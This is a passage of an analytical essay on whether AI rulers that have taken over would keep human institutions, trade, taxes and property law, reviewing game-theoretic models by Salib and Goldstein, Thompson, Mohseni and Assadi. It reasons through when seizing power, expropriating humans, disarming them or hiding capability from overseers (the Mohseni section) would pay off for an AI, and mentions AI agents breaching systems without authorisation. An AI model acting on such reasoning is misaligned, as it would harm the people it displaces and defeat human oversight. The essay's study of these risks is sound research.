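
Salib and Goldstein begin with a world in which AIs have no legal rights. Companies own them, and a company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goal has every reason to switch it off or retrain it, with the police and the courts on its side. The AI has a matching reason to disable humans first. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower or destroy the other for good, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The payoffs are:

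| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it would be one with any payoffs in the same order.

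Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted helps only in some cases. Suppose that under such a right, humans who exploit an AI get 3,500 and leave it 1,500. The AI would rather obey than fight, since fighting would get it only 1,000, and humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone, which would get them only 3,000. But if exploiting the AI yields 3,999 in total instead of 5,000, humans can't give it more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000 themselves. Humans also lose whatever the right gives the AIs, so the AIs would suspect that humans meant to withdraw it later.

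Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a sale, buyer and seller each get 1 if nothing changes hands and 3 if both perform, but one who takes the goods or the money and gives nothing back gets 5. A court that makes cheats pay damages cuts the 5 to 2, so both sides perform. A gain of 3 is trivial next to 5,000, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 sales, each has earned 5,001. For this to work, AIs would also need the right to sue people who harmed them and the right to own property, since otherwise anyone could confiscate their earnings. Salib and Goldstein add that once AIs had wealth to lose, legal penalties could deter them as they deter companies.

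Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value that people and AIs may place on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more sales before trade was worth more than an attack. But if each sale were worth 0.1% less to the parties than the one before, even endless trade would be worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, less than an attack. For trade to be worth more, the discount per sale has to stay below 0.06%. It easily could with billions of sales a year, but the AI must still expect trade with humans to remain valuable for a long time.

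Trade seems to reduce violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But none of the people in these studies could build a replacement for their trading partners.

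Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out AIs that could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it, which describes AI rulers almost by definition. After a takeover, no human court could impose the penalty that reduces a cheater's payoff from 5 to 2 in the model, so the rulers would keep their side of a trade only if they wanted the trade itself enough.

AI rulers might need human institutions even if they were better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and can do her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires her anyway, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost billing. This principle, called comparative advantage, can make a slower worker worth paying. Similarly, an AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers,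 because that would free its computing time for something it valued more.

An AI short of energy would do the maintenance itself, because it would use less energy than human workers would. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

### Taxing people instead of robbing them

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson drops the assumption that humans can fight back. Thompson imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight and always wants more resources. The AI needs zinc to make paper clips, and it can either buy the zinc from the humans who own it or steal it.

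If governments can punish theft, and would lose less by doing so than by letting it pass, the AI buys. Thompson then supposes that it is too strong for any government to punish. If there are rival AIs nearby, people can move to another AI's territory and take their capacity to produce zinc with them, so each AI takes less in order to keep them. If people have nowhere to go, the AI has a choice between taking everything at once and taxing them. Let S be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year from people who no longer have much reason to produce, and T what it could get every year from a tax. Let δ be the value it places today on a unit of zinc it will receive next year. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

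δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5. The AI will tax if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. With a δ of 0.9, taxation is worth 300 to it over time and theft only 145. A sufficiently patient AI therefore takes only some of what people make. Thompson expects it to be patient, because software doesn't age. He also warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed for safety, could make a powerful AI more destructive.

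A patient AI might go further and limit its own power. Thompson points out that rulers have sometimes done this to encourage their subjects to invest. An AI could commit to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share, or due process before it took anything, and collect more in the long run because people would produce more. This is probably the best selfish reason an AI ruler could have for keeping something like a court.

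People may have some bargaining power even if the AI has only one chance to take from them. They can produce just enough zinc for themselves and refuse to make more until the AI pays in advance, since it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. The AI will pay if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Thompson adapts this argument from a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

Thompson observes that the same reasoning applies to a slave-owner, who would provide food, healthcare and education up to the point where they stopped paying for themselves. Hospitals and schools might therefore do well under an AI ruler even if its subjects had no rights.

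Thompson's result depends on T being larger than s, meaning that working people must yield more zinc than the AI could get after robbing them. Suppose the AI could take over the mines and extract 40 a year with its own machines, more than the 30 it would get in tax. It would then do better by taking everything, however patient it was. Patience might even make things worse for people, because a patient AI would be willing to spend years building the machines. Thompson replies that an AI's computing power would have better uses than making zinc. This reply again relies on comparative advantage, so it fails if the people use up something the AI needs more than it needs computing power.

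### How much leverage humans would need

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the philosopher Aydin Mohseni models what happens as an AI comes to need people less, and asks when a bargain with it would leave humans better off than they were before AI existed. He points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If the AI could ruin people in a conflict, they might accept a peaceful agreement that left them much poorer than people were before AI.

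In his model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. Four numbers matter most when the AI doesn't care about people:

- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human help. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 it doesn't need people.
- x̄ is the share of resources that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If humans get less than this, the AI loses their help.
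- xₕ is the share that makes humans exactly as well off as they were before AI.
- γ is the damage humans can do if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.

An exchange can leave both sides better off only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, xₕ).

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive when humans use them. Humans then need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before, so xₕ is 0.1. If labour and institutions need a fifth of the resources, x̄ is 0.2, and exchange can work only while the AI's independence is below 0.8. The table shows why, using an AI that could produce 100 with all the resources and full human help.

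| Independence | Output if the AI keeps everything | Output if it leaves humans a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 80 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 |

At an independence of 0.9, the AI can't solve the problem by leaving humans only a tenth. Human institutions would then stop working, and the AI would produce 0.9 × 90 = 81, less than the 90 it gets by keeping everything.

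Mohseni's formula adds γ, the human ability to do damage, to the right-hand side, so this ability can make up for the AI's declining dependence on human institutions. At full independence the AI has no use for those institutions, so the fifth no longer matters. To get their tenth, humans must then be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's output.

In this model, a more capable AI is not necessarily less willing to trade. If its capability rises a thousandfold, its output rises a thousandfold with or without human help, so the choice between them stays the same. But greater capability makes human threats weaker. People who could wreck twenty data centres could destroy 20% of an AI's data centres if it had a hundred, but only 0.2% if it had ten thousand.

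Threats are also a poor basis for a lasting arrangement, because an AI that fears people but doesn't depend on them would be better off without them and has a strong reason to disarm them. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand" system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if the AIs took over. Humans would have to hide it from rulers who were looking for it, or build it so that the rulers couldn't safely switch it off.

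Institutions could survive in this model even while people became worse off. If labour and institutions needed only a twentieth of the resources, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would leave humans only that much, provided that a conflict would leave them with even less. On the measure Mohseni uses in his calculations, human welfare would fall from 0.63 before AI to 0.39. In the main example, by contrast, institutions need twice as much as people do, so the AI would have to leave humans better off than before for as long as it needed those institutions.

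People also have leverage only if the AI can't replace them with other people. If ten countries can each make the chips the AI needs, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would in a conflict. Mohseni concludes that to keep their leverage, suppliers have to control the input jointly or be the only ones who have it. A small group that owned the chip factories might do well until the AI was almost independent, while everyone else lost their bargaining power much sooner.

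Some human institutions are useful to humans in a way they aren't to AI rulers. A trade union, a cartel or a national government can get thousands of people to refuse together, even if each of them is replaceable. AI rulers would want the electricity company to keep working but would have good reason to dissolve the electricians' union.

### Whether the need would end

Mohseni assumes that AI's independence from people rises with its capability and doesn't claim to prove it. Dependence would end once AI could do all the work that people do and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. He allows that new kinds of work for people might keep appearing, in which case dependence might never end. Salib and Goldstein suggest that it could last longer because training data for some tasks may be hard to get, robot hands might remain clumsier than human ones, and AIs trained on human writing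 might prefer to have people do certain things. They don't expect these human advantages to last forever, and it is hard to see any of them lasting for thousands of years.

Comparative advantage could last longer, but it guarantees only that human help adds something to the AI's output. Mohseni's condition requires that help to be worth more than the resources people need. If people raised the AI's output by 1% and needed 10% of the resources, the AI would do better without them. Competition among AIs for human workers wouldn't solve this, because no AI would bid more than the workers added. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that comparative advantage could keep people in well-paid jobs. According to Mohseni, he makes an exception if energy can be turned into computing, since starving people to run more AI could then be profitable. AI rulers with their own chip factories would be in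 roughly that position, so a chip shortage, the case most favourable to human workers, would probably be temporary.

Biology has examples of partners declining or disappearing once they were no longer needed. Mitochondria have long lived inside most complex cells and supplied them with energy, but one single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential job. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, though people had nothing against the animals. Mohseni says that when very unequal partnerships last, the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction, as people do with farm animals.

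A patient AI that expected to become independent of people would have good reason to delay seizing power until it was, because it would then need fewer concessions from them. It might move earlier if it expected its owners to delete it or a rival AI to act first. An AI that still needed people could therefore take over, but it might not need them for long. If independence started at 0.5 and rose by 0.05 a year, exchange in the earlier example would stop working after six years.

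People might not know how much of that time was left. In Mohseni's model, if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then highly capable AIs, including aligned ones, hide their ability whenever hiding it is easy enough. So people might still believe that the rulers needed them after the robots were ready.

Humans would also find it hard to trade their present leverage for future protection. Suppose stopping an AI's development would leave humans with 60 units of value and the AI with 40. Continuing would raise the total to 1,000, but the AI would then be strong enough to give humans only 20. Humans therefore stop it, although both sides would prefer a split of 100 for humans and 900 for the AI. A binding promise would solve the problem, but the AI might later outwit whoever enforced it. Mohseni advises building such commitments while humans can still halt development. After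 a takeover they would no longer have that leverage, so any guarantees for human institutions would have to be in place already.

### Law without leverage

Some people expect law to protect humans even after they have lost their economic value. Mohseni attributes a version of this view to Robin Hanson, who argues that the most important thing is a law all parties accept, under which people could live on income from what they own. Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights also relies on law, at least while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking its promises.

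Mohseni replies that an institution can protect a weak party by imposing a loss on a strong party that breaks the rules, but only while that loss and the AI's dependence together exceed the share humans need. In the earlier example, a court that could impose a 15% loss on a fully independent AI would secure humans their tenth. If the AI's output quadrupled and the loss stayed the same size, the loss would be less than 4% of output, and the AI would do better by ignoring the court.

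A law could still bind an AI after humans had lost all leverage, but something other than humans would have to enforce it. Mohseni suggests this could be another AI, in which case people would depend on how much it cared about them, or a constraint built into the ruler, which is a form of alignment. Either way, the problem of aligning the ruler becomes one of aligning the enforcer. He may be too quick to assume that the enforcer must care about humans, because an AI might punish lawbreakers for its own reasons, though it would then protect people only as a side effect.

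Mohseni also models a population of AIs in which some leave humans a share and others keep everything. Those that keep everything have more to grow with, so they spread unless somebody punishes them. Suppose law-abiding AIs leave humans a tenth of their resources, and monitors catch half of the lawbreakers and confiscate half of each one's resources. A lawbreaker then expects to lose 25% of its resources to keep an extra 10%, so the law-abiding AIs spread instead.

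This can change if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because fewer of them do their job as lawbreaking spreads. In this example, once more than 60% of the AIs are lawbreakers, the expected penalty falls below 10% and the rest become lawbreakers too. A court with AI judges could therefore function well for a long time and then fail suddenly. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. After a takeover, the obvious outsiders would be humans, but the AIs could ignore their findings.

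### AIs that need nothing

Barnett, whose 2024 argument Mohseni discusses, says that an AI that doesn't need humans has less reason to harm them. People who want only material comfort can be satisfied with few resources, and an AI whose goal has an upper limit may have no use for what they own. Thompson thinks that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal. It might still harm people through pollution, and he suggests that they could pay it to stop, though it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needed nothing from them.

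Barnett has a point, because being needed can be dangerous. The slave-owner in Thompson's example controls people because their labour is valuable. If an AI ruler had no use for human labour, it would have no reason to make people work, to count what they produced or to stop them from leaving.

Mohseni agrees that humans lose nothing if an independent AI can get everything it wants without touching what they have. But he replies that an AI with insatiable goals would also want people's land, energy and materials, and could get them without a war by outbidding people. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an AI's goals would be insatiable, and nobody knows whether training will produce goals of that kind.

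If the goals have no limit, the AI has to care about people for them to remain as well off as before. Mohseni represents this as a weight between 0, where only the AI's own goal counts, and 1, where only human welfare does. For a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power, the weight must exceed

κ/(κ + u′),

where κ is what the AI can make from each unit of resources and u′ is what a little more would be worth to humans at the share xₕ. If humans need a tenth of the resources, the required weight is about 0.73 when κ is 10, 0.96 when it is 100, and 0.996 when it is 1,000. Mohseni cautions that such numbers depend on the units, so only the trend towards 1 means much.

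By contrast, Christiano and Greenblatt think even slight kindness might keep people alive, but they assume that people need far less than a tenth of the resources. If people needed only a billionth of the resources to match their old position, u′ would be enormous, and an AI with a κ of 100 would need a weight of only about three ten-millionths. If growth made resources more productive for people as fast as it did for the AI, the required weight would stay at 0.73 instead of rising. Mohseni doubts that technology could reduce people's need for land, food and energy indefinitely.

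Human institutions are harder to satisfy than human appetites if people want them to restrain the AI. Mohseni accepts Barnett's argument for people who care only about consumption, but not for people who also want to be able to correct the AI. Let c be the weight people place on control, ρ the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI, and g the value of its goal to the AI. If no amount of consumption could make up for losing all control, a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power must care about people with a weight of at least

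ρg/(ρg + c).

With c at 0.5 and g at 1, the weight would have to be 0.17 if humans corrected the AI one time in ten, and 0.5 if they did so half the time. The more often a court overruled the AI, the more the AI would have to care about people to accept the court. This holds even for an AI with limited goals, which might fund a court that settled divorces but would be less willing to accept one that could stop its projects.

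### Which institutions would be useful

Salib and Goldstein, Thompson and Mohseni don't rank particular institutions. Their arguments suggest, though, that a selfish AI ruler would look at what an institution supplied and whether people could use it to organise a refusal. On that basis, one might expect something like this:

| Institution | While the rulers need people | After they stop needing people |
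|---|---|---|
| Power grids, ports and chip factories | essential, but good places for a strike | AIs and robots can run them |
| Tax offices | useful for taking a steady share | little worth collecting |
| Hospitals and schools | useful for keeping workers healthy and skilled | no use |
| Local courts and police | useful for preventing disputes that interrupt work | little use |
| Elections | some use in calming people, but they could produce a hostile government | no use |
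| Human-rights courts | mostly an obstacle | no use |

The power grid would be among the first things an AI ruler had to protect. The grid would need engineers who knew the local equipment, managers who could schedule repairs, and some way of paying them. The ruler would probably treat the engineers well for a while because it needed them. But they could also do the most damage by stopping work, so it would want to automate their jobs as soon as it could.

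Tax offices would be especially useful to the ruler in Thompson's model. The ruler would need to know who produced what and how much it could take before people stopped bothering to produce, and a tax office already has the records and staff to work this out. The forms and inspectors might stay the same, but the ruler would control the revenue instead of the government.

It is less clear whether an AI ruler would keep elections. People might obey an elected mayor more readily than an AI, and the ruler could learn from the results where discontent was growing, though it could also learn that from surveillance. But a national election could bring in a government that called a general strike. A cautious ruler might allow elections for town councils and abolish those for any office that could coordinate a whole country's workers.

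An AI ruler would have the least need for human-rights courts, because their main purpose is to protect people from those in power. Thompson's ruler might accept due process to encourage production, but it would only need to offer this to people who produced something it wanted. A court could serve that purpose by protecting engineers' wages, without also protecting prisoners, the sick and the retired. A ruler would keep a court that protected those people too only if it cared about them or had reason to fear the consequences of closing it.

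Once the rulers stopped needing people, these institutions would be of little use to them, but they might not close them all. A town council that decided where to put the benches would use almost none of their resources, and it might go on meeting until the rulers wanted the land. Property law might remain useful, because AI rulers could need it for dealing with one another.

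## Whether AIs would keep human property law

AI rulers that no longer needed people might still need property law, because each of them would own things that the others could take. If they relied on the same system of ownership as people do, robbing people might damage that system, and each AI that took part would have to worry about being robbed next. The argument requires there to be many AIs, but they don't have to be kind or buy anything from humans. All the evidence for it comes from how humans behave.

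### From Hanson's retirees to Assadi's Alaskans

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Robin Hanson describes asking his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want. Most wanted robots that were weak, short-lived and low in status. Experts at a workshop he had just attended would accept very capable robots, but only if the robots had the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing. He argued that someone forced to emigrate would look for a country with work, cheap goods and little crime, and would care much less how its people answered surveys about their values.

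While robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are vastly more capable, he expects people to be more like pensioners choosing a country to retire to. They will have few skills to sell, so they will depend on the locals to respect their savings. He thinks this could go well for a long time if the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

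Hanson doesn't explain there why powerful robots would stick to that law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that law works because a very large group commits in advance to side with whoever is being robbed. To rob a minority safely, conspirators have to persuade a majority to change sides at once, and anyone they approach might report them. Even if they succeed, they belong to a smaller group that has shown it will rob minorities, and many of them should expect to be in the next minority it robs.

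Neither part of this mechanism depends on kindness. The post acknowledges that compassion and conformity may also help keep human societies law-abiding, and that AIs might have less of both. As a test, it proposes looking at people whom most of their neighbours wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. It tentatively concludes that the law still protects them a good deal.

Guive Assadi gives the fullest version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't take everything in Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states have enough votes to change the constitution and would easily win a war. Part of the reason is that other Americans care about Alaskans,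 but Assadi thinks the main reason is that a seizure would make everyone else fear for their own property, and they would work and invest less.

He expects AIs to see the same danger in robbing humans, even after human labour has become worthless and people live entirely on rents and dividends. Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AIs property, by contrast, depends on AIs wanting to trade with human workers.

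Assadi also denies that respect for property is a human instinct that AIs would lack. Hunter-gatherers typically made a successful hunter share his kill, using ridicule, ostracism and occasionally murder. Assadi argues that large societies came to protect property because complex economies work badly otherwise. If that is right, AIs running a complex economy would have the same reason to protect property, whatever they felt about people.

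### What has to be true of the AIs

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows everyone else, because a single ruler would have nobody to frighten. Whether that could happen depends partly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AIs that improve their own software could set off a runaway process. Based on recent history, Assadi thinks the odds that r is above 1 are roughly even, but he expects returns to be lower when researchers can't add chips or outside data. He puts the chance of a runaway at 5–10%. These are personal guesses from noisy data.

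His argument also depends on AIs arriving gradually. Their abilities are uneven, so he expects a long period in which AIs work alongside people in the same companies and own things under the same laws. By the time people become economically useless, AIs will have built their own wealth under the system they inherited. They would then have a practical reason to respect human titles. An AI that had bought a factory from a human would own it only because the human had owned it first, so cancelling human titles could raise doubts about many of its own.

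The AIs must also have something to lose, so Assadi wants those with stable, lasting goals to have the right to refuse work, earn wages and hold land or shares. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, asked why any company would build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi answered that companies could train AIs to hand over their wages, or the law could give the company a share. Filan pointed out that anyone who could train AIs so reliably could simply train them not to rob people. Assadi agreed that there would then be much less reason to give AIs property rights, but he expects later generations of AIs to drift from the values of the early ones.

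In 2026, AI agents breached the computer systems of several real organisations without authorisation. This is weak evidence about whether AIs would keep human property law, because the agents owned nothing they could have lost if that law had broken down.

Finally, the AIs must not be too good at acting together. If they could all agree to rob humans but never one another, and could fully trust that agreement, they would have no reason to fear the precedent.

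This argument fits a world in which AIs grow rich peacefully better than one in which they seize power. If one AI took over alone, it would have no rivals to worry about. If several took over together, they would already have shown that they could agree on a plan against humans and carry it out. They would also have begun by seizing a great deal of property, since companies own the AIs and the computers they run on. Among takeovers, the argument applies best to one by allies who stop trusting one another after they win. Such a falling-out is easy to imagine, since the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals within a few years of defeating Germany together.

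### How large a loss would protect people

A simple calculation shows how much damage would be enough to deter the AIs. It is only an illustration, and it ignores the cost of fighting. Suppose humans hold a share h of all wealth and receive the same share of the economy's output. If the AIs take everything, output falls for good by a fraction L, because everyone is more afraid and invests less. The AIs had 1 − h of the old output and now have all of a smaller one, which is 1 − L. They gain only if

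L < h.

If humans hold 3% of wealth, a permanent loss of 3% cancels the gain, and anything larger makes the AIs worse off.

The same threshold applies to a single AI's fears. If the AIs divided the humans' 3% of wealth among themselves, each would become about 3.1% richer. If the robbery also raised an AI's chance of later losing everything by more than three percentage points, that AI would do better on average to leave humans alone. People might become safer as their share shrank, since with 0.1% of wealth, they would need the AIs to fear a loss of only 0.1%. But robbing such an unimportant group might also frighten fewer AIs, so people would become safer only if L fell more slowly than h.

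These figures assume that all the AIs take part and share the proceeds. A smaller group could keep everything it stole and leave others to bear most of the damage. If the group starts with a share s of the wealth, it gains as long as

L < h/(s + h).

| Robbers' share of wealth | Loss of output needed to deter them, if humans hold 3% |
|---|---|
| 97% (all the AIs) | 3% |
| 50% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 23% |
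| 1% | 75% |

Fear of a general decline would therefore do little to stop a small group of AIs that could get away with robbing humans. The other AIs would have to stop or punish the robbers. They would have a reason to, since they would share the damage and get none of the proceeds.

The loss also has to last if it is to deter a patient AI. Suppose output fell by 30% for ten years and then recovered completely. An AI that discounted the future by 5% a year would value the loss at about four times the gain from taking the human 3%, so it would not take it. An AI that discounted by only 1% a year would come out slightly ahead by robbing people, because it would care more about the centuries after the slump. Patience therefore protects humans here only if the damage is permanent, whereas it protects them in Thompson's model of an AI that taxes people rather than robbing them.

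L is hard to estimate. Assadi's example is Russia after the Bolsheviks took over land and factories and tried to abolish private trade. He says industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the combined population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Losses of that size would deter almost anyone, but a civil war caused some of them. The Bolsheviks were also robbing the peasants who grew the food and the owners who ran the factories. AIs that robbed people who produced nothing would not lose any production directly, so the whole loss would have to come from what other AIs concluded about their own safety.

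### Drawing the line at humans

The AIs might conclude that they were perfectly safe. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that a precedent frightens people less if there is an obvious boundary around the victims and no other boundary like it. Robbing humans could then look like a special case. A clear boundary would also make the robbery easier to organise, because each AI could guess which side the others would take without conspiring with them. In the calculation, L would be close to zero, so even a very small human share would be worth taking.

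Human property systems have often protected some people while excluding others. In the American South before the Civil War, courts reliably protected white planters' land and treated enslaved people as the planters' property. This did not lead planters to conclude that they might be enslaved next. AIs could similarly keep an orderly system of property in which humans owned nothing, or in which AIs owned humans.

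Assadi replies that AIs will differ from one another as well as from humans. He imagines weak, middling and strong AIs working in the same economy. If the strong ones rob humans for being useless, the weak ones will notice that they too will be obsolete one day, with only their savings left. A rule that only workers may keep their property is therefore bad for them, as it is for anyone who expects to stop working.

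That gives AIs a good reason to reject a rule against the useless, but not a rule against humans, since no AI will turn into a human as it ages. Assadi thinks AIs would be more likely to form alliances that included some humans, or to divide among themselves, than to unite against all of humanity. This is plausible if AIs and people have worked together for decades. LessWrong's post expresses a similar hope that there will be many kinds of robot and mixtures of robot and human, which would blur the boundary. After a takeover, however, the AIs would have just united against humans, and the boundary between AIs and humans would be the most obvious one.

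Filan tests the argument on animals. Humans could spare pigs in the hope that more powerful AIs would follow their example and spare humans, but hardly anyone does, and he believes that even most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians. Assadi answers that animals don't respect one another's lives, so there is no shared rule for people to break, and that most people have never thought about AIs judging them, whereas AIs would always know that stronger AIs might come later. Assadi's answer is reasonable, but Filan's example still shows that intelligent beings can see a bad precedent and ignore it for an immediate benefit.

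Assadi suggests that even AIs confident of never becoming obsolete would have to worry about a strike by the rest. If weaker AIs did 40% of the world's work and worked 10% less in response to the robbery of humans, output would fall by 4%, which is more than the human 3% is worth. Filan objects that the strong AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. The weaker AIs might threaten to destroy the computers first. Assadi adds that an economy will probably always have a use for small, cheap AIs in simple repetitive jobs, so the strong AIs would end up having to build more of them.

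The abolition of slavery in the United States raises a different doubt. In 1865, the government freed millions of people whom the law had treated as property and paid most of their owners nothing. This was one of the largest cancellations of property in history, but owners of farms, houses and railways elsewhere did not generally conclude that they would lose theirs next. They understood that the principle applied to owning human beings. AIs that freed themselves from their owners could apply a similar principle and leave other property alone, which would help landowners and hurt people whose wealth was in AI companies. They could also announce a principle that excluded all humans from owning property. How other owners respond to an expropriation depends on how they explain it, so we can infer little about L from the size of the taking alone.

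### Coordination and the first breach

Assadi gives two reasons why even rational AIs would find it hard to act as one. They might hide their real strength from each other, and they might be unable to make promises that bind their future selves. Letting others inspect their code wouldn't solve this, since neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside. Even a jointly built enforcer, of the kind Forethought suggests, might contain a weakness that one party secretly built in to exploit later.

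Coordination would be difficult for AIs, but robbing humans might not require much of it. AIs that couldn't settle a complicated dispute over patents might still agree that humans no longer own anything. Any reliable way of enforcing treaties would also give them less need to uphold human property rights as a precedent, because they could promise to respect one another's property and leave people out of the agreement.

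A more capable party doesn't always rob a less capable one. Assadi compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon has software and legal arrangements that the man may never understand, but it doesn't take his cart. He argues that humans don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, whereas AIs could make offers that people understood. Filan replies that advanced AIs might rely on kinds of agreement that no human could follow, so people might be to them as ants are to us. Assadi thinks humans would still take part at whatever level they could understand, as the ice-cream seller does, provided both sides had started in the same system.

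The comparison leaves out the police. Amazon and the ice-cream seller both operate under a state that neither controls, and if Amazon's employees stole his cart, he could call police who don't work for Amazon. After a takeover, the most powerful AIs would control the police, and his safety would depend on whether those AIs restrained each other.

Having many AIs makes a conspiracy harder to organise, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will break the rule against expropriation. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of expropriating somebody, and worries that once one had done it, the others would have less reason to hold back. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one breach would be 39% among a hundred AIs and 99% among a thousand. Assadi agrees that such a chain reaction is possible and somewhat concerning, but hopes that the AIs would police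 one another.

The outcome then depends on how the other AIs treat the first AI to rob humans. If they confiscate what it took and return it to the human owners, the rule against theft may become stronger. If they keep what they confiscate, humans have lost their property, but the AIs have still punished a thief, so each AI could still feel safe from theft.

### Losing property without a robbery

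AIs could also take human property without breaking any law. They might tax land at what it would earn in its most profitable use. If a block of flats could house computers that earned a hundred times the rent, human owners would have to sell or let the building to whoever ran the computers. A tax on matter or energy would be even harder to avoid, since people can't live without either.

The tax could be the same for everyone and still drain human wealth, because AIs would have wages as well as savings. Suppose a family lives off investments that earn 5% a year, spends 2% of its wealth each year, and pays a 4% annual tax on everything it owns. Its wealth shrinks by 1% a year, and after a century it has about 37% left. An AI with the same investments could pay the tax out of its wages and keep getting richer.

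People might be able to avoid this by owning shares in the whole economy. If AI-driven growth raised the return on the family's investments to 10%, its wealth would grow by 4% a year despite the tax. Some AIs might also oppose the tax, because it would ruin any AI that had stopped earning. They could exempt retired AIs but not humans, though, so the problem of where they draw the line would return.

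British rule in Bengal shows how landowners can lose their land to a tax soon after the state confirms their rights. In 1793, the East India Company made private ownership of land more explicit by recognising large landholders as owners, and it permanently fixed the revenue they owed. If they paid late, it auctioned their estates. Many estates changed hands in the following decades. The buyers were mostly other Indians, so the land stayed among the Company's subjects. If AIs were bidding at such auctions, humans might lose the land altogether.

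Voluntary deals could have a similar effect. AIs that thought much faster than people and understood them well might persuade them to sell for too little, lend to bad borrowers or sign contracts they didn't understand. If each generation lost a fifth of its inheritance this way, only about 11% would remain after ten generations. Human law already protects children and some vulnerable adults from bad bargains. AI rulers could protect all humans in the same way, but the more they did so, the more people would be like wards whose guardians manage their money.

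### What conquerors left in place

Assadi argues that when stronger societies took over weaker ones in the past, total expropriation was rare. British rule left some Indian royal houses with their lands and titles, including the rulers of Hyderabad, who lost their state only in 1948, after India became independent. He tells Filan that members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. (Tlaxcala had fought on the Spanish side, so its treatment is better evidence of how conquerors reward allies than of how they treat the people they defeat.) He also repeats a story that the Mongols planned to kill the population of northern China and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead.

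The story about Yelü Chucai also shows why these cases are weak evidence about AIs. He saved the Chinese by pointing out that they could pay taxes. The British needed Indian landholders to deliver revenue and Indian princes to keep order cheaply. The Spanish in Mexico wanted tribute and labour, and local nobles knew how to collect them. Most conquerors kept institutions that helped them use their new subjects, but Assadi's argument is supposed to work when the subjects are of no use.

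In Peru, an Inca institution survived the Spanish conquest because the conquerors had a use for it, but the people subject to it would have been better off if it hadn't. Under this system, called the mita, the Incas had required communities to supply workers in rotation. The Spanish adapted it in 1573 to provide labor for their silver and mercury mines, and it lasted until 1812. More than 200 communities had to send a seventh of their adult men. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell compared districts just inside the system's old boundary with similar districts just outside it. Almost two centuries after the mita ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less, and the share of children with stunted growth was about six percentage points higher.

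Conquerors who wanted land more than labour behaved differently. The Cherokees had adopted settled farming and a written constitution, and they took their case to the US Supreme Court, which ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokees west, and thousands died.

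Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from the American point of view. President Jefferson had earlier tried to persuade Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needed much less land, so that the United States could acquire the rest. Assadi argues that the country's breaking of its agreements under President Jackson taught other nations further west not to trust it and made later wars more costly. He may be right about the wars, but he doesn't estimate their cost or compare it with the value of the land. The removal also didn't make white Americans fear for their own farms. The state took land from Native Americans and gave white lottery winners secure titles that they could sell or leave to their children.

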